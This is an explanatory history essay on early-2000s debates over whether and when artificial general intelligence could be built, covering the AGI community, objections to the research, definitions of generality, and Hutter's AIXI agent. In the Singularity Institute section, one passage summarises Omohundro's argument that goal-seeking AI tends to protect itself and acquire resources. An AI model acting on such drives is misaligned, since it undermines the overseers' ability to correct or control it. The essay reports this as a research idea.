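# Early debates on the feasibility and timing of artificial general intelligence in the 2000s

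## Who were the AGI researchers of the 2000s?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can learn and solve problems across many domains at roughly human level or above, though authors differ on the exact test. By the early 2000s most researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) had put that goal aside, but a small group took it up again under the new name. Ben Goertzel, a mathematician who ran the software company Novamente near Washington, did much of the organising. The group also included Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University; Peter Voss, an engineer who had taken a software company public; Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel and would later co-found the AI laboratory DeepMind; and Eliezer Yudkowsky of a small nonprofit, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

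These researchers agreed that a general machine was possible and that work on it should start at once, but they disagreed about what was missing. Some thought computers were still too slow, some that nobody had found the right algorithms, and some that machines knew too little about the world. The disagreement affected forecasts, because people could estimate a date from the trend in computing prices only if they thought computing power was all that was missing. Nobody could settle the question in 2005, but the progress in AI since 2012 bears directly on it.

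### The turn to narrow AI

The founders of AI in the 1950s wanted to build thinking machines, but several ambitious projects with that aim failed. Mainstream researchers then turned to specific domains and special-purpose solutions, partly because the general problem had proved so hard. Wang (2007) dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction he still updates. In his view, it left AI divided into loosely related subfields with no common foundation.

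Goertzel and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin, a software developer who worked with him, called the products of this turn "narrow AI". In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, they defined narrow AI as programs that show intelligence in one specialised area, such as playing chess, diagnosing illness, driving a car or proving theorems. They granted that some of these programs worked extremely well, but they complained that success in one area did not carry over to another.

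Voss's favourite example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. He told Camille Morhardt on Intel's InTechnology podcast that the intelligence was that of the engineers who had worked out how to make a computer play chess well. The machine could not even play checkers. If Voss is right, a stronger chess program is not evidence of progress towards general intelligence.

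A mainstream researcher could answer that specialised programs were steps towards the larger goal and at least had a clear test of success. The AGI group doubted that such programs would together lead to general intelligence. Wang wrote in a 2006 paper, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the field should instead study general-purpose systems that adapt to their environment and cope with too little knowledge and too few resources. The group also had a famous ally in Marvin Minsky, one of AI's founders. Goertzel and Pennachin opened their book with his remark from 2000 that the field had so far produced "collections of dumb specialists in small domains".

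### The book and the name

Goertzel had wanted to build what he privately called "real AI" since his teens, and he took his doctorate in mathematics because the AI taught in computer science departments in the 1980s did not interest him. He told Muehlhauser in a 2013 interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that until about 2002 he had thought it hopeless to look for a community. Then he sensed that attitudes might soon change. He said he wanted to make it easier to attract money and volunteers to his own projects, though he also hoped to help other people's.

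Goertzel's first step was an edited book. Wang dates the start of the work to 2001. Goertzel had to search for contributors, since he needed people who were doing relevant research and were willing to appear in a book about AGI. Goertzel and Pennachin (2007) list contributors including Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter, who wrote mathematical theories of ideal learning machines; Yudkowsky; and Lukasz Kaiser, who later co-authored the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the network design behind today's language models.

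Springer published Goertzel and Pennachin's *Artificial General Intelligence* on 30 November 2006, with a 2007 copyright date. The authors had written most of the chapters in 2002 and 2003, so the book mostly reflects opinion from about four years before its publication. In a text reproduced by the bookseller AbeBooks, the editors wrote that AGI work differs from ordinary AI research in trying to engineer general intelligence "in the short term".

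The working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel feared it would cause offence, since a chess program is also real AI in its way. In his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel says that he emailed friends for suggestions and accepted Legg's proposal, "artificial general intelligence", as the best on offer, though he didn't love it. Voss, however, told Morhardt that he, Goertzel and Legg tried out various titles in 2002 and settled on this one together. The Lifeboat Foundation's biographical page *Peter Voss* dates the coinage to 2001.

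The surviving documents do not settle who first proposed the phrase, but it was in use by 2002. That year, Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, listed his chapter as forthcoming in a book titled "Real AI: New Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence". The book's working title evidently combined the old name and the new one for a while. Neither man's account is reliable to the year, since both wrongly date the book's publication to 2005, and Goertzel's blog post dates the second AGI conference to 2010 instead of 2009. Both accounts include Legg in the conversation, but it is unclear whether Voss helped choose the name.

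Goertzel decided against "strong AI", the term that the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil was using, partly because its natural opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to people who had built good programs. The philosopher John Searle had also already used "strong AI" to mean the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. "General intelligence" had the advantage of recalling the *g* factor, the general ability that psychologists try to measure with IQ tests. Goertzel never thought the new name was perfect, because no real system will be good at every kind of problem.

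None of them knew that Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology in 1997. Gubrud warned of arms races in which countries with fully automated arms industries would feel pressure to build up, and then to strike, before their rivals did. He defined advanced artificial general intelligence as systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can do almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Such systems did not have to be conscious or resemble a brain. Gubrud used the phrase first, but Goertzel's book and meetings brought it into wider use.

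### A workshop, two conferences and a journal

In 2005 Goertzel began working with Bruce Klein, a futurist interested mainly in human immortality, who had come to film him for a documentary. Goertzel persuaded Klein that AGI could solve the biological problems of ageing and asked him to raise money for it. Investors were not interested, so Klein concluded that he and Goertzel should first improve the whole field's reputation by holding a meeting.

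Goertzel and Klein held the first AGI workshop in Bethesda, Maryland, on 20 and 21 May 2006, with about 40 researchers attending. Klein handled the logistics and Goertzel invited people he knew. They charged nothing so that the right people would come, and covered the costs themselves, with Klein paying most, from what Goertzel described to Muehlhauser as quite limited personal funds. The workshop convinced Goertzel that many AI researchers had AGI ambitions, and even projects, that they hid to protect their reputations. He may well be right, but he drew this conclusion from a small group that had chosen to attend a free meeting on AGI. The proceedings, Goertzel and Wang's *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence* (2007), open with the editors' replies to common objections, including that it was too early to start.

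The first full conference, AGI-08, met at the University of Memphis from 1 to 3 March 2008. The call for papers, Klein's *CFP* (2007), invited symbolic, connectionist (neural-network), evolutionary, robotic and mathematical work, as well as approaches the organisers had never heard of. The organisers particularly wanted projects with a coherent theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan for implementing it on a computer, and some existing results. The AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Papers* reports 49 accepted papers. Their subjects include cognitive architectures (fixed designs of memories and processes meant to support a whole mind), virtual animals in the online world Second Life, and a plan to build an artificial brain in China.

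Goertzel wanted a meeting open to any method because he thought earlier discussions of human-level AI had tied the goal too closely to particular methods. This openness drew people who would otherwise have worked alone, but it also left the group without a shared research programme or an agreed measure for comparing designs. Wang still describes the community as not having converged on a common objective or technology.

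AGI-09 followed in the Washington area, where researchers polled some of the attendees on when they expected human-level machines. The group launched the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* the same year. Wang ran it and chose to publish a small number of good papers. In 2013 Goertzel was still hoping to get the journal into the Science Citation Index, a database that many universities use to decide which publications count towards a career.

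Interest in human-level intelligence also revived within mainstream AI in these years. AI Magazine devoted its summer 2006 issue to achieving it through integrated systems, and the guest editors included Patrick Winston of MIT and Nicholas Cassimatis of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Cassimatis then joined the programme committee of AGI-08, whose sponsors included the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main American society. The AGI researchers worked outside the field's prevailing interests, but they were less cut off from its institutions.

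### Who took part, and who paid

The AGI-08 programme committee was a fair cross-section of AGI researchers. Of the 40 members Klein listed, 22 gave a university as their affiliation, ten gave a company, and the rest were in research institutes and government laboratories such as Los Alamos. The companies included IBM, Intel, Ricoh and Cycorp, where Douglas Lenat was writing common-sense knowledge into a database by hand. Serving on a committee takes little work, and most of the members earned their living from something other than AGI. Far fewer worked on a complete general system as their main job.

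Some AGI researchers had companies. Goertzel and Pennachin were developing the Novamente AI Engine at Novamente, which also sponsored the group's Artificial General Intelligence Research Institute, according to web3.lu (2013), a personal website. Voss founded Adaptive Artificial Intelligence in 2002, after five years of private study, and in 2008 set up a second company to sell what the first had developed. Academics such as Wang, Hutter and Stan Franklin, the Memphis professor who chaired AGI-08, had salaries and the freedom that came with them. Students entered the field through their supervisors; Legg, for example, took his doctorate under Hutter. Nobody had a budget close to that of a large industrial laboratory, which should temper any judgement of how far the designs got.

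The field also included futurists, some of whom wrote papers for a workshop that followed the main sessions at Memphis. Hugo de Garis, who led the Chinese brain project, contributed "The Artilect War", on a future conflict over whether to build godlike machines, and J. Storrs Hall wrote on "Engineering Utopia". Judging by the AGI Conference's *AGI-08 Conference*, the main programme was much more sober, with sessions on architecture, language, reasoning, learning and brain modelling, though one panel was titled "Catalyzing the Coming AGI Renaissance".

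The group had no conference before 2008 and no journal before 2009, so it did much of its arguing by email. The two public lists that mattered most were Goertzel's AGI list, where people discussed designs and how soon they might work, and SL4, which Yudkowsky had started for discussion of the more extreme prospects of technology. SL4 stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling an idea about the future is. The readerships overlapped, and Klein sent the call for papers for the Memphis conference to SL4. An amateur on these lists could argue with a professor and get an answer the same day. But nobody reviewed the posts, so a date mentioned casually in an email deserves less weight than one defended in a paper.

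### The Singularity Institute and the transhumanists

Yudkowsky's chapter in the 2006 book was a theory of how to build a general mind, and he signed it as a research fellow of the Singularity Institute. The institute's name refers to the idea that machines able to improve their own design would soon become too advanced for humans to understand. The institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shared people with the AGI group. Goertzel, for example, was an adviser to it in 2013. Both groups expected machines with general intelligence, possibly soon, and thought their arrival would matter more than almost anything else.

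Goertzel and the institute differed over what to do first. The institute's central task was "Friendly AI", which Luke Muehlhauser, its director at the time of the interview, had described as making sure that the first self-improving machines would be friendly to humans and stay so. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that this built too many assumptions into the problem. He preferred to ask how to raise the odds that the world stays acceptable by human values as AI and other technologies advance, a question whose answer need not involve self-improving machines. He also thought that safety researchers should work with people who were building things, and spend less time proving theorems about systems that nobody could build.

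Wang reports that most AGI researchers expect their work to benefit humanity, and he wants it to go faster so that the open problems, including safety, get solved. Someone at the institute would find it alarming to speed up the work before solving safety, since the institute thought the first success might be the last chance to get the goals right. The builders did consider safety, though. At the Memphis workshop, Steve Omohundro presented "The Basic AI Drives", which argues that almost any goal-seeking system will tend to protect itself and acquire resources unless its designers prevent it. The paper became a standard reference in AI safety.

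Transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome the limits of the human body, had a third aim. They wanted AGI largely for its benefits, above all longer life. Klein is the clearest example, and Goertzel later became vice chairman of Humanity+, a transhumanist organisation. A person who hopes that a machine will cure ageing has an obvious reason to want it within his own lifetime. This hope may have influenced some forecasts, but it does not show that they were wrong, and many of the academics at Memphis did not share it.

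### The terms of the argument

"Human-level AI" is the older phrase for a machine that matches people across most mental tasks. In a talk printed in a futurist journal, Goertzel (2007) noted that mainstream conferences had begun to hold workshops under a similar name, which he disliked. He and Wang define AGI by its ability to learn. An AGI need not solve every problem, but it has the potential to solve any problem in any domain "given proper experience". Their later definition, in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a 2012 volume, stresses the ability to generalise to fundamentally new areas.

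Gubrud's definition depends on whether the machine can do the work. A program that knows almost nothing but learns as a child does would satisfy Wang's definition but not Gubrud's, at least at first. Gubrud's might include a program that did most jobs well but learned nothing new on the job, which Voss would not call AGI. Two people can therefore expect the same machines but give different dates for AGI.

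Writers compared computers with estimates of what a brain does by using two measures of computing speed. MIPS stands for millions of instructions per second, and FLOPS for floating-point operations per second, which are sums done with numbers in scientific notation. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, though people also use the name loosely for the steady fall in the price of computing. At that rate, computing power grows about thirtyfold in ten years and a thousandfold in twenty. Anyone who believes that AGI needs a thousand times the power now affordable can therefore predict a wait of 20 years, but an error of a factor of a thousand in the brain estimate would change that prediction by another 20 years.

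The three answers to what was missing are these:

- On the **hardware-limited view**, available computing power sets the pace, and general machines become feasible roughly when computers match the brain.
- On the **algorithm-limited view**, computers are already fast enough or soon will be, and the right methods have yet to be found.
- On the **knowledge-limited view**, progress waits on how much a system knows about the world.

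Gubrud relied on the first when he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec's claim that computers would equal brains, cost for cost, within a few decades. Lenat's Cyc project is the purest example of the third, since its staff thought they would have to encode at least a million facts. Most of the people who built systems leaned towards the second, but few held only one of the three. Voss, for example, insists that intelligence is the ability to learn and has little to do with how much one knows, but he also told Morhardt that one of his biggest worries had always been where a machine would get its common sense.

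## Why did most AI researchers think the goal impossible or premature?

Most AI researchers doubted that anyone should be trying to build a general machine, mainly because of the record of earlier attempts. Wang and Goertzel give two examples: the General Problem Solver, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that was supposed to treat all problems in the same way, and Fifth Generation Computer Systems, a Japanese national project of the 1980s. Both fell short of their goals, and most AI researchers thought neither had made dramatic progress towards them.

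Researchers who stuck to narrow problems could also point to the field's growing rigor. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig wrote in a widely used textbook that it had become more common to base claims on theorems or hard experimental evidence than on intuition, and to show relevance to real applications. Researchers who had watched this change had some reason to distrust people who wanted to go back to designing whole minds.

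In the introduction to the 2006 workshop volume, Wang and Goertzel replied to eight common objections:

- AGI is impossible.
- There is no such thing as general intelligence.
- Special-purpose systems do better.
- Current AI already covers the goal.
- It is too early.
- AGI is hype.
- The research is not fruitful.
- AGI is dangerous.

Both men made many of the same points in other writings. The objections vary a lot in quality, and nobody could consistently hold all eight, since a person who thinks AGI is impossible has little reason to fear it.

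### Proofs of impossibility

Some people claimed to have proved that no computer could think as humans do. The best-known argument, from the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Gödel showed that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement without a proof. Lucas and Penrose argued that a computer follows formal rules, so there is a true statement that it cannot prove but a human mathematician can see is true. They concluded that the human mind does something no computer can do.

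The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. She can do so only if she knows that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about whatever rules govern their own thinking. The theorem also applies only to systems that never contradict themselves, and people often do. Wang wanted a machine that prefers the conclusions its experience best supports and revises them when new evidence arrives, not an infallible one. Gödel's theorem does not rule out a fallible machine that does mathematics as well as fallible people do.

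Wang also thinks that "Is AGI possible?" is the wrong question if intelligence comes in degrees, and that researchers should ask how to measure a machine's intelligence. That is sensible, but it will not reassure a sceptic who doubts that any machine will reach the human level. Failed projects probably mattered more to working researchers than the philosophical proofs did. In 2006 Wang wrote that many people had given up the goal as "unrealistic, even for the future", a practical judgement that is much harder to refute than a proof.

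### Is any intelligence general?

Even human intelligence, the usual example of general intelligence, is not very general. Bats echolocate far better than people can, and a cheap chess program beats every grandmaster. People may seem general mainly because they judge generality by tasks people can do. Some in the AGI group shared this doubt. Goertzel and Wang's workshop volume includes a chapter by Eric Baum whose theory implies that human intelligence is "not in fact general".

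Goertzel had conceded that truly general AI would need infinite processing power, which is probably not physically possible. He added that nobody yet had the mathematics to say how much generality a given amount of power could achieve. In April 2008 a correspondent on his AGI mailing list thought the need for infinite resources was trivial and made the stronger claim that any powerful and useful intelligence must be narrow in a sense, because its algorithms must contain strong assumptions about the world.

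The argument depends on the credit assignment problem, the problem of working out which action in which situation produced the present result. An agent that assumes nothing cannot dismiss any detail of its situation as irrelevant. The correspondent gave the example of a kitchen, where a full description even in ordinary words would run for pages, covering the open door, the three cupboards, the fly on the right-hand window and so on. If the agent works from raw pixels and has to consider the past as well as the present, the number of possible situations grows exponentially.

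A camera with 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^100 different images, or about 10^30. A sequence of ten such images can occur in 2^1000 ways, or about 10^301, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. An agent that treated each sequence as a separate case would almost never see the same case twice, so it could almost never reuse what it had learned. If the designer assumes that only the latest image matters and that each pixel adds its own fixed amount to the outcome, the agent has only about 100 numbers to learn, but it will do badly wherever those assumptions are false.

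More computing power cannot replace assumptions altogether. If every possible future were equally likely, the past would carry no information about the future, and even an infinitely fast computer would guess the next pixel correctly only half the time. AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent, avoids this problem by treating simpler worlds as more probable. That assumption is very weak, so AIXI is extremely general. But it has to consider every program that might be producing what it observes, which no real computer can do. Hutter also defined a version that considers only programs up to a chosen length, but each extra bit of length doubles the number of possible programs.

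The correspondent also argued that a machine can learn how to learn, and so find better assumptions for itself, only by using some fixed procedure. If that procedure is too general, the machine faces the same exponential search one level up. On this view, experience can never remove all of the machine's limits.

The correspondent was right that a useful learner needs assumptions, but those assumptions can apply to many domains. For example, objects usually persist when nobody is looking at them, and similar situations usually have similar outcomes. Both are as true in a workshop as in a kitchen, so a learner that relies on them could still be useful across a huge range of tasks. Baum's theory is consistent with this. He argued that evolution found compact mental programs that exploit the structure of the world, and that people can write new programs for new problems only because they already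 have enough guidance. This guidance evidently applies widely, since people can learn calculus and chess, for which evolution did not directly prepare them.

Baum's theory offers less hope of building AGI soon. If evolution supplied most of the guidance, engineers have to supply it themselves or find a way for a machine to learn it. Baum suggested that "weak methods", general search techniques that use little knowledge of the problem, might not be enough.

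A weaker sense of "general" survives, and some AGI researchers had used it from the start. In *Essentials of general intelligence*, Voss (2002) defined general intelligence as the domain-independent skills needed to acquire a wide range of domain-specific knowledge. This definition allows for built-in assumptions and for failures. Wang and Goertzel claimed in the workshop volume that an AGI has the potential to solve any problem in any domain. That is harder to defend, because a learner with fixed assumptions will be unable to learn some problems. Their 2012 definition avoids this difficulty because it requires intelligence to apply to various environments, though not necessarily all possible ones, and doesn't require solutions to be correct or optimal.

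The weaker sense makes AGI easier to defend but harder to recognise, because if generality is a matter of degree, no sharp line separates a narrow system with a very broad range from a rather limited general one.

The psychologist Steven Pinker raised a different objection in a debate about whether larger deep-learning models will lead to AGI. He thinks the concept of general intelligence is meaningless. Psychologists can measure the *g* factor, but he compares it to horsepower, a meaningful quantity that does not explain how a car moves. This is a good reason not to look for a single ingredient called general intelligence, so it applies more to Wang, who believes that intelligence is fundamentally one mechanism, than to Goertzel, whose designs combine many processes. It does not show that a machine cannot learn a wide range of skills, which is all that Voss's definition requires.

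### Whether better tools add up to a mind

Even if a general system is possible, a special-purpose one will usually do any given job better. Wang agreed. He compared a general system to a pair of hands. For any task, someone can design a tool that works better than bare hands, but a bundle of tools cannot replace them. A system with only ready-made solutions gets stuck on problems its designers did not expect. Wang wanted to build a general-purpose system that would become specialized by learning, as a child does while growing up, and could later revise its expertise.

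This is a good defence of the scientific goal, but it is less useful to a customer with one known problem, who has no reason to pay for a machine that could also learn to do other things.

Other researchers accepted the goal but thought that existing AI research was already leading to it. Separate groups could study vision, language and planning, and someone could combine the results later. Wang thought this would fail because solutions to specific problems mix general principles with tricks that work in only one domain, and the two are very hard to separate afterwards. For example, many programs defined a concept by a strict test that a thing either passed or failed, although psychologists had long abandoned this as an account of how people categorise things. Strict tests work well in a simple domain that never changes, but a program that depends on them handles unexpected cases badly. Programs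 built on different assumptions are also hard to combine, even though passing data between them is easy.

Wang and Goertzel wrote in 2012 that most AGI researchers shared this doubt about bundling narrow systems. But one chapter in the workshop volume started from the hypothesis that existing algorithms together already had most characteristics of human-level intelligence, though no single algorithm had them all. On that view, the remaining task was to combine the algorithms into adaptive hybrids.

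Later events have supported neither side. Wang now includes ChatGPT, which came out of mainstream machine learning, in his list of representative AGI projects. That counts against the idea that mainstream methods could not lead towards general systems. But he classifies it as a project that extends a single technique rather than one that connects separate modules, so it is not a success for bundling either.

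### The mainstream calls for human-level AI

Several of the most senior people in mainstream AI agreed that the field had gone in the wrong direction. Wang noted in June 2007 that calls for general-purpose systems had returned since 2004, inside and outside the mainstream. He used the phrase "the summit is still there!" to sum up the mood at anniversary events, where people looked back on the field.

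Wang and Goertzel cite "(AA)AI: More than the Sum of Its Parts", Ronald Brachman's 2005 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, for the point that AI had become so fragmented that fitting the pieces into one intelligent system would be difficult, if possible at all. Brachman may have favored a different remedy from theirs, since Wang also lists the address as the argument for a hybrid approach, in which researchers develop the individual functions first and connect them afterwards.

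Nils Nilsson of Stanford was closer to the AGI group. Wang credits him and Alan Turing with proposing to build a machine that starts as a child and learns its special skills, and cites Nilsson's 2005 work to support organising an AI system around an intelligent core.

John McCarthy, who had named the field and helped to organise its founding meeting at Dartmouth College in 1956, published "From here to human-level AI" in 2007. He thought existing computers were powerful enough for human-level AI. But at the Dartmouth anniversary in 2006, he said that AI had been harder than expected. His remark supports the sceptics, since he had underestimated the problem himself and few people had worked on it longer. However, he did not conclude that researchers should give up on it.

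Nilsson and McCarthy were already well established and could say what they liked. It is less clear that many younger researchers followed them. In 2007 Goertzel estimated that at least 50 of the 2,000 people at an AI conference were interested in talking about human-level intelligence, and he called this progress. Wang judges that the subject became less taboo in these years but remained far from popular.

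### Was it too early?

A researcher who shared McCarthy's goal could still think that 2006 was too early to pursue it. Machines could not reliably name the objects in a photograph, follow an ordinary conversation or apply common sense. A whole mind needs all of these abilities, and researchers could hardly test a design for one until the parts worked, so the cautious plan was to get the parts working first. The field had also started too soon once before, and it lost much of its credibility when its predictions failed. And since AGI researchers had no agreed measure of progress, a project might go on for a decade before anyone could tell that it was failing.

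Goertzel answered that the necessary ideas had arrived. In his preface to Goertzel and Wang's volume, he admitted that nobody had built a program with even roughly human-level general intelligence, but he thought researchers now had "a sufficiently rich intellectual toolkit" to design such programs in detail and make serious attempts at building them. As evidence, he compared the volume with an earlier book, whose chapters, mostly from 2002 and 2003, described early-stage projects and contained mathematics that assumed almost unlimited computing power. By 2006 his contributors were reporting specific experiments, and the new volume had enough detailed designs for a chapter comparing four of them.

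The experiments were modest. In one, Goertzel's Novamente system learned to play fetch in a simulated world, with repeated partial rewards for getting closer to the right behaviour. Another chapter mainly described how Novamente ought to behave once its builders had finished all its major parts. Moving from theory to small experiments was progress, but no one could infer from it how far away the goal was. Goertzel granted in the same preface that this was hard to predict objectively.

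Wang and Goertzel also objected that the critics' advice to wait makes sense only if something will happen in the meantime to make the problem easier. If narrow research does not add up to a general system, another 20 years of it will leave AGI researchers roughly where they started. In their 2012 chapter, they argued that general-purpose AI has its own set of problems, which only partly overlaps with that of mainstream AI, so someone has to work on the general problems directly.

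Wang had a related answer to people waiting for faster computers. He defined intelligence as the ability to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources. Faster machines make some hard problems easy, but a system will always face others for which it lacks the time or information. Designers must deal with this scarcity sooner or later, so there is no point in waiting for it to end. This is a good reason to study scarcity early, but it does not show that the computers of 2006 were powerful enough to run a mind, because even a very efficient mind needs some minimum amount of computing.

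Much of this dispute comes from two meanings of "too early". Critics who meant that success was not close had a strong case, and some optimists in the AGI group accepted part of it. Legg (2009), in *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, his annual blog post on predictions, thought that researchers already understood some important parts of an AGI design, but he told a reader in a comment below the post that "serious mountains" remained in the technical details.

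Critics who meant that nobody should start yet had a much weaker case. The AGI group was small and had very little money. A large field could let a few dozen people try without giving up much, even if the odds were poor, and it would have learned something from a serious attempt that failed. The objection was stronger against moving a large part of the field's budget to AGI.

### Hype, poor results and danger

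The charge of hype had some basis. Wang wrote that the early excitement about AI led to ungrounded hype and failed predictions. A person who promises a thinking machine can attract attention for years before having to show one. Wang tries to avoid this by treating any claim that AGI has arrived, or will arrive in a certain year, as a personal opinion. Goertzel was less careful. In the same preface in which he called the date hard to predict, he announced that the "AGI Winter" was thawing and said he was confident the field would look dramatically more advanced in another two or three years.

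Overconfidence of this kind does not show that AGI is infeasible, so the charge of hype fails as an argument against the research, though it can still be a fair complaint about how people talk. *Stop treating ‘AGI’ as the north-star goal* (2025) makes this complaint and asks researchers to help the public separate hype from reality, because AI products now affect billions of people. The stakes were much lower in 2006, when exaggeration mostly hurt the reputation of the AGI group itself.

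The complaint about poor results was harder to answer. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks AGI research mostly seems stuck on the same problems of reasoning and common sense that AI has had for at least fifty years. He is not hostile to the aim, since he himself worked in AI to build agents that operate in the world much as living beings do. In 2007 Wang listed Brooks's humanoid robot Cog among the representative AGI projects, but later removed it because it was no longer active.

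Goertzel admitted to Muehlhauser in 2013 that AGI research had not yet had a dramatic success, only "diverse, modest successes". He and Wang had argued in 2012 that the growing number of results in narrow AI had not brought clear progress towards general intelligence either. Even if that is fair, it shows only that both approaches had fallen short. Wang also argued that intelligence lies in how widely and how fast a machine can learn, so a test of what it can do today is the wrong measure. AGI researchers could have met this reasonable standard by showing a system that learned one unfamiliar skill after another. By Goertzel's account, nobody had done anything so striking, so Brooks's criticism holds for the period up to 2013.

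Anyone who fears that AGI is dangerous is, if anything, assuming that its builders will succeed, so the fear is not a reason to think AGI impossible or far off. The workshop included a panel on how to ensure responsible AGI, and Wang reported in 2007 that most researchers in the field thought they should build such machines if they could, though some outsiders disagreed. In a published dialogue (Muehlhauser 2012), Muehlhauser and Wang disagreed about whether the danger called for more research or for slowing down. Wang preferred speed, but that answers the concern only if safety research keeps up with capability research, which faster work on AGI in general does not guarantee.

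### The cost to a reputation

Even researchers who found all eight objections unconvincing had to consider their careers. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that the researchers who hid their interest in AGI were "ashamed to admit it to their peers". He advised anyone founding a similar field to expect people, including some they respect, to call them foolish more than once. He thought the conferences had made the subject more legitimate, as had an article on AGI in AI Magazine that he wrote with co-authors from IBM and from the older tradition of symbolic AI.

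Legg described the same thing at the end of 2009, when he was working at the Gatsby Unit, a neuroscience and machine-learning institute at University College London. He said that most of the AGI researchers he knew had almost no internet presence and did not mention AGI in their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank" by other academics. Legg did not read Goertzel's mailing list, and he warned that the people who argued there were a very particular subset of the field. His evidence is therefore at least partly independent of Goertzel's, although the two had worked together.

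This kind of stigma can sustain itself. If researchers leave AGI out of their papers, a student who searches the literature will find few respectable people working on it and may decide the subject is not respectable. These omissions also mean that a count of publications from the 2000s will underestimate how many researchers were interested. Nobody can say by how much, since Goertzel and Legg were both describing people they happened to know.

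Some of the scepticism had causes other than fear of embarrassment. In the comments on Legg's post, Carl Shulman pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, disagreed very strongly with Legg's forecast. Legg replied that Tenenbaum approached the question from cognitive science, which Legg thought unlikely to help much with AGI. Legg had already conceded to Shulman that the few people who shared his estimates were quite likely a biased sample.

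## What designs did they propose?

Wang sorts AGI projects into three strategies for building a complete mind, each with a typical difficulty. In a hybrid strategy, researchers connect functions that they developed separately, but the underlying techniques may be incompatible. In an integrated strategy, they design the overall architecture first and then build modules to fit it, but the modules are hard to specify and coordinate. In a unified strategy, they start from one core technique and extend it step by step, but a single technique may not be enough for a complete mind.

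Wang's table of leading projects lists AIXI, NARS, Cyc and Jeff Hawkins's brain-based model as "unified", and OpenCog, Soar and LIDA as "integrated". It lists none as "hybrid", which fits the group's doubts about bundling narrow systems. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, required infinite computing power, while Wang's own system, NARS, could run on an ordinary computer, though slowly.

### AIXI

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) asks what would remain of the AI problem if computing power were unlimited. A machine could play perfect chess by searching every line of play to the end, but driving a car would still be hard because nobody has stated precisely what the machine should compute. Hutter tries to state this with AIXI, an agent that acts as well as possible on what it observes, knowing nothing in advance except that the world follows some computable rule.

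The agent lives in cycles. In each cycle it takes an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, which is just a number. It tries to collect as much reward as it can over the next *m* steps. Veness, Ng and colleagues (2009), in *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, give a one-line formula for the action that AIXI picks at time *t*. With *x* standing for an observation and its reward together, it amounts to this:

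$$\text{best } a_t = \arg\max_{a_t} \sum_{x_t} \max_{a_{t+1}} \sum_{x_{t+1}} \dots \max_{a_{t+m}} \sum_{x_{t+m}} R \cdot W, \qquad W = \sum_{q \text{ that fits}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right:

- Each *q* is a program that might be generating the agent's world, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. *W* is a sum over every program that fits, meaning that it reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and also produces the particular future under consideration.
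- Each of these programs counts with a weight of 2^−ℓ(*q*), so every extra bit of length halves its weight.
- *R* is the total reward in that future.
- The alternating sums and maxima are the planning. The agent averages over what the world might do and assumes that it will choose its own best action at each later turn.

Suppose that only two programs fit the agent's history, one 10 bits long and the other 13. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the agent gives it a probability of 8/9. If the shorter program is correct, action A yields a reward of 1 and action B yields 0. If the longer one is correct, A yields 0 and B yields 5. The expected reward is then about 0.89 for A and 0.56 for B, so the agent chooses A. If B yielded 10 instead of 5, its expected reward would be about 1.11, and the agent would choose B even though the longer program is less likely to be correct.

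AIXI learns without a separate learning procedure, because any program that makes a wrong prediction drops out of the sum and the remaining programs share its weight. Hutter took this method of prediction from the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, who had published it in 1964, and combined it with the standard theory of rational decisions. The predictions improve quickly. If the shortest program for the true world is *K* bits long, the total expected squared error over the agent's life is at most *K* × ln 2, or about 693 when *K* is 1,000. Since this total is finite even for an agent that lives forever, the errors must eventually become very small.

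Hutter shows with a heaven and hell example that good predictions do not guarantee good results. In one possible world, taking action 0 first leads to maximum reward forever, and taking action 1 first leads to none. In another, the effects are reversed. An agent that cannot tell which world it is in must still choose, and either choice permanently loses all reward in one of them, so no agent can be the best in every world. Hutter proved a weaker claim, that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in all worlds and strictly better in one. He still believed that AIXI was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

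Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can calculate the weights. A computer has to run a program to check whether it reproduces the agent's history, and some programs run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of these in advance. A computer could get closer to AIXI's choice by running more programs for longer, but nobody could tell how close it had come.

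### The price of a computable version

Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and gives each of them at most *t* units of time per cycle. Before running them, it searches all mathematical proofs up to a chosen length and keeps only the programs for which it finds a proof that they never overestimate their reward. In each cycle, every remaining program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn, and AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate.

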